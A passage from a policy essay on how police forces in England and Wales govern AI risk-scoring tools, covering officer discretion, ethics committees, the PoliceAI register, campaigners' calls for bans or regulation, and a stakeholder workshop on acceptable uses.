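The best reply to Green is that officers have facts no institution can have. However long a force tests a formula, it can't know in advance that a man will turn up at his former partner's workplace on a particular afternoon. The officer who takes her call learns this within minutes, but it can't affect the result if the officer isn't allowed to override the score.

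Green accepts much of this. He values officials' discretion because it lets them respond to individual circumstances, and he doesn't want algorithms to run unsupervised. But he says that if an algorithm leaves out something essential to a decision, the agency should add it or stop using the algorithm. Taken literally, that requirement would rule out every tool that predicts violence, because no tool's data can include a threat made that same afternoon.

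An officer who handles 40 cases a year can't tell whether the tool wrongly flags one ethnic group twice as often as another, but an analyst with 10,000 cases can find out in a day. It therefore makes sense for the institution to check the tool's pattern of errors and for the officer to check the individual case. Neither check can replace the other, so a force can't excuse a tool it has never tested by pointing to the officer who reads its output.

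### Chief officers decide and others advise

In England and Wales, each police force usually decides for itself whether to approve a tool it wants to use. According to a government factsheet, *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), each chief officer decides when and how to use AI. The table shows who else has a say in late 2026.

| Body | Role | Can it stop a force using a tool? |
|---|---|---|
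| Police and crime commissioner | Elected official who holds the chief officer to account | Can press the chief, who makes the decision |
| College of Policing | Publishes guidance | No |
| Ethics committee | Reviews proposals and advises | No |
| PoliceAI | New national centre that tests tools and helps forces adopt them | No |
| Courts | Rule on whether a force acted lawfully | Yes, if someone brings a case |

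*Building AI-enabled tools and systems* (2025), the College of Policing's main guidance for people running AI projects, states that it introduces no new obligations. It tells readers to consult it alongside several other documents, including the AI Covenant of the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), in which the chief constables who run the forces commit to shared principles for using AI. The covenant gives nobody outside policing the power to enforce it.

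The College of Policing's guidance page *Governance* (2025) says no force should deploy AI without ethical scrutiny. It strongly encourages an independent ethics committee for tools that pose a high risk to people's rights. The commissioner's office should convene the committee, which should have an independent chair and include academics and people with policing backgrounds. Its members should represent local communities as far as possible.

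A committee like this can ask awkward questions while a tool is still easy to change. In Durham, for instance, it could have found out how much discretion custody officers really had by asking whether they were allowed to send a suspect to Checkpoint after HART had forecast high risk.

A chief constable is free to ignore a committee's advice. The College says a force should record the advice and how it affected the decision, but it asks forces to publish such documents only "where appropriate". The public may therefore never learn that a chief went ahead despite a warning. The committees' future is also uncertain, because the government plans to abolish the commissioners whose offices convene them.

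The best-studied committee advises West Midlands Police on the data projects the force proposes. Marion Oswald, who helped write Durham's ALGO-CARE checklist, and colleagues published a study of the committee's work in 2024. The committee can question a new risk model, but it is less likely to learn what an officer types into an ordinary AI office assistant, and the force later made the best-known AI mistake in British policing by using one.

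### PoliceAI and its register

PoliceAI began work in April 2026 and is part of a £115 million, three-year programme for AI and automation. The College of Policing hosts it for now, and it is due to move into a planned National Police Service. Its laboratory will test commercial and open-source systems for all forces, which makes sense because few forces have staff who can test them well.

However, its tests may not cover the tools that score individuals. The *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* factsheet lists the uses that the government thinks have high potential: handling evidence and other information, identifying suspects and missing people, running control rooms, and back-office work. Individual risk scoring isn't among them. The factsheet also says that chief officers, not PoliceAI, will make the ethical judgements on whether police should use a tool.

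The list is not a ban, and several forces already use predictive analytics to manage domestic abuse risk. RUSI also notes that the Ministry of Justice reportedly began a "Homicide Prevention Project", since renamed "sharing data to improve risk assessment". If PoliceAI focuses on paperwork and video, these more dangerous tools could get the least national testing. Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* reports that a Northumbria University project that mapped police AI recommends independent national evaluation of tools beyond facial recognition.

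A public register could help outsiders more. PoliceAI is developing it with CENTRIC, a research centre at Sheffield Hallam University, according to the government's announcement, *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*. Each entry should explain what a tool does, why police use it, what risks it carries and how the force limits them. The NPCC's *New AI centre to free up frontline time* promised a first version in autumn 2026. PoliceAI does not appear to have published it by late November, so outsiders cannot yet check whether it will include tools that score individuals.

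The register may have gaps. The government expects it to follow the exemptions in freedom of information law. *England and Wales growing gap between power and regulation of police AI*, by the civil liberties group Statewatch, warns that forces could therefore leave out information to protect investigations or commercial interests. Statewatch also concludes that completing the register will not be compulsory. The government says it "will act" if chief constables don't complete it, but doesn't say how.

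Voluntary disclosure has worked poorly. A national standard asks public bodies to publish details of their algorithms. Central government departments must follow it, but police forces do not have to. Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) report in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* that only two records of police algorithms had been published by 2025.

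The definition of AI could create another gap. According to the government factsheet, the police's chief scientific adviser uses the term only for machines that match or exceed human intelligence by learning from data or interpreting it. A force could reasonably say that this excludes a weighted checklist, even one that determines which women get help.

The planned entries also describe how a force makes sure a tool is reliable before using it. That would have revealed little about Bristol's child exploitation model, which got much worse after it lost the council's data. For a risk tool, the register should also give current precision and recall, errors for each ethnic group, and how often officers override the tool. The force could update these figures once a year.

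### Rules a force writes for itself

Marina Ahmad, a member of the London Assembly, examined the Metropolitan Police's rules in a report in November 2026. LBC's *Junior police officers told to 'do their own legwork'* quotes it at length. Ahmad credits the force with "impressive and substantial" internal rules on AI, but objects that the force wrote them itself and can loosen them whenever it likes. Outside bodies can mostly only make recommendations. She wants a specific law on police AI and an independent regulator.

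She goes too far in saying that self-imposed rules are "not, in reality, a constraint". General data protection and equality law still bind the force, and a court can examine its policies. Jorgensen and colleagues report that in April 2026 the High Court rejected a challenge to the Met's policy on live facial recognition because it found that the policy constrained officers enough. They also report that Essex Police paused its own facial recognition a month earlier, after a study it had commissioned found that the system performed differently for black people. Internal checks can therefore work, but campaigners and researchers have watched facial recognition closely for years, and few risk scores get that attention.

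Ahmad also worries about lost skills. Officers become experts partly by spending hours on the evidence, and if AI does this for them, new officers may never learn to recognise when a tool is wrong. She recommends that officers keep doing some of the work by hand. Green cites older research in which automation weakened people's skills, so the concern is reasonable, although nobody seems to have measured this in police risk assessment. In domestic abuse work, the most important skill to protect may be noticing what information is missing from a file.

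She adds that a cyberattack could take down systems that risk assessments depend on, and wants the force to have a tested fallback for each system. For a risk tool, the fallback would be officers who can still grade a case without it, so keeping up their skills serves both purposes.

### Copilot's football match and the pause

In 2025 West Midlands Police were preparing material on a proposal to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters from a match at Aston Villa that November. They used information from Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant, which described disorder at an earlier match. Thorne recounts in *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* that the earlier match had never taken place.

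This case involved an assessment of a crowd rather than an individual, and Copilot produces text, not risk scores. But it is still worrying for anyone who relies on human review. A force that missed an invented football match, which anyone could have checked in a minute, could easily miss a mistaken forecast, which is much harder to check.

Thorne, a computing lecturer at Cardiff Metropolitan University, wrote in October 2026 that forces in England and Wales had been told to pause some uses of generative AI in criminal justice work, including preparing court statements. Alex Murray, the head of PoliceAI, wanted them to slow down until the systems had been properly assessed. The pause may have begun much earlier, since IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (2026) reported one in June. The pause shows that a national body can get forces to change their practice without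 a new law, but neither Thorne nor IBTimes UK says that it covers risk scores.

Thorne distinguishes between reading an AI system's output to see if it looks reasonable and checking it against the original evidence. Only the second is a real safeguard, and it uses up some of the time the system saved. The same is true when an officer checks a risk score against the file.

The courts have caught at least one abuse. In September 2026 the Court of Appeal criticised an officer who had asked Copilot to write a victim's statement that would secure the highest possible sentence (Dolan and Hill, 2026, *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*). The offender raised the matter when he sought permission to appeal. When an officer wrongly grades a woman's case as low risk, she usually has no hearing at which a lawyer could ask how the officer reached that grade.

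In October 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct, which investigates serious complaints against officers in England and Wales, was running two investigations into alleged gross misconduct involving AI. It warned police chiefs that officers could commit misconduct without realising it if their force's AI policy was unclear or out of date, and said it would be concerning if some forces still had no policy.

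That warning partly addresses Green's concern about blame, because it tells chiefs to put their own rules in order. But the investigations are into individual conduct, and an officer who misuses a chatbot could lose their job. A chief who buys a bad risk model and never tests it is much less likely to face this kind of investigation.

### Prohibition or regulation

Amnesty International wants governments to ban AI for predictive profiling and risk assessment in policing, migration and welfare. Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* summarises Amnesty's June 2026 report. Amnesty argues that the data needed to predict whether someone will commit a crime "does not and cannot exist", in Computer Weekly's words, because human behaviour is adaptive and can't be determined in advance. Developers therefore use substitutes such as police records, which over-represent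 groups that already face discrimination.

On this view, better testing would not make the tools acceptable. Alexander Laufer, a researcher at Amnesty, says the tools turn "statistical, hypothetical suspects into actual suspects". A person may then face an investigation or lose benefits, and can't challenge the decision because nobody explains it. Fair Trials, which also campaigns for a ban, objects to HART on similar grounds, including what it calls racist postcode profiles.

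A tool can be useful if the people it flags are attacked or offend much more often than the rest, even though Amnesty is right that nobody can know what a particular person will do. The Manchester formula identified such people better than officers did. Under a ban, officers would still judge risk from the same skewed records, which is why some researchers prefer an imperfect tool to none.

The case for a ban is strongest where a high score leads to punishment or surveillance, as it does with most of the systems Computer Weekly describes. Many of those systems looked for benefit fraud, including one that the Swedish authorities suspended in November 2025. The case is weaker where a score brings a victim extra protection. It's unclear whether Amnesty's ban would cover such tools, because its report mainly concerns systems that look for potential offenders.

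In *Demand Limits on Police AI*, Liberty, the campaign group whose newsroom helped investigate Avon and Somerset's models, asks for regulation instead. It wants compulsory independent testing before police use any AI system on the public, continued monitoring, and a ban on systems that prove unsafe or discriminatory. People would have a right to know about an AI-assisted decision and to challenge it. A well-funded regulator would enforce these rules.

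These demands would fix the main weakness of the present arrangements, which is that only the chief officer has to approve a tool. But Liberty's demand for a named, accountable human behind every AI-assisted decision needs care. If that person is always the constable who clicked "accept", the constable would become the scapegoat Green warns about. The register could also name the chief officer who approved the tool.

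A regulator would still have to decide how many false positives are tolerable when a flag leads to a patrol, and how many when it leads to someone losing their liberty. Nobody can work out those limits from statistics, so it matters who takes part in setting them.

### What mixed groups found acceptable

Jorgensen and colleagues held a one-day workshop, focused on racial bias, to find out which uses of AI in policing people would accept. Fifteen police officers and staff, 11 community representatives and four academics worked in mixed groups to rate 13 uses as low, medium or unacceptable risk. The table shows some of the results, leaving out groups that gave no rating.

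| Use | Low | Medium | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting who will reoffend | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Predicting who will become a victim | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Advising whether to continue an investigation | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Live facial recognition | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Mapping crime hotspots | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Predicting reoffending was the only use rejected by every group that rated it. The study's summary says participants rejected three uses "outright", but for the other two this means only that the average rating was above medium. Groups objected to the whole idea of predicting reoffending, and one asked whether the predictions would prevent any reoffending. Some participants suggested asking instead what would help a person not to reoffend, such as housing or work.

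They were more open to predicting who will become a victim, as long as officers also considered other information and remained accountable for the decision. But they feared officers would rely on the tool too much and that it would underrate the danger to black women because people already see them as less vulnerable. They also wanted survivors to help check the questions.

This fits the view that false positives are easier to accept when a flag brings help. It also makes the government's priorities look sensible, since the factsheet leaves out the use these groups disliked most. But participants were judging the tools in principle, after reading short information sheets. They might have judged reoffending tools differently if they had compared them with officers' unaided forecasts, or victim tools more harshly if they had seen how many of the women later killed in Spain had low scores.

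The workshop was also small, and every group considered the uses in the same order, so tiredness or earlier discussions may have affected later ratings. The organisers recruited mainly through a police programme on race, which left out people who refuse to work with the police. One of the researchers was a paid contractor for the Met. Jorgensen and colleagues say that the workshop doesn't represent public opinion, and that a force would be misusing their work if it cited the workshop as proof that it had consulted communities.
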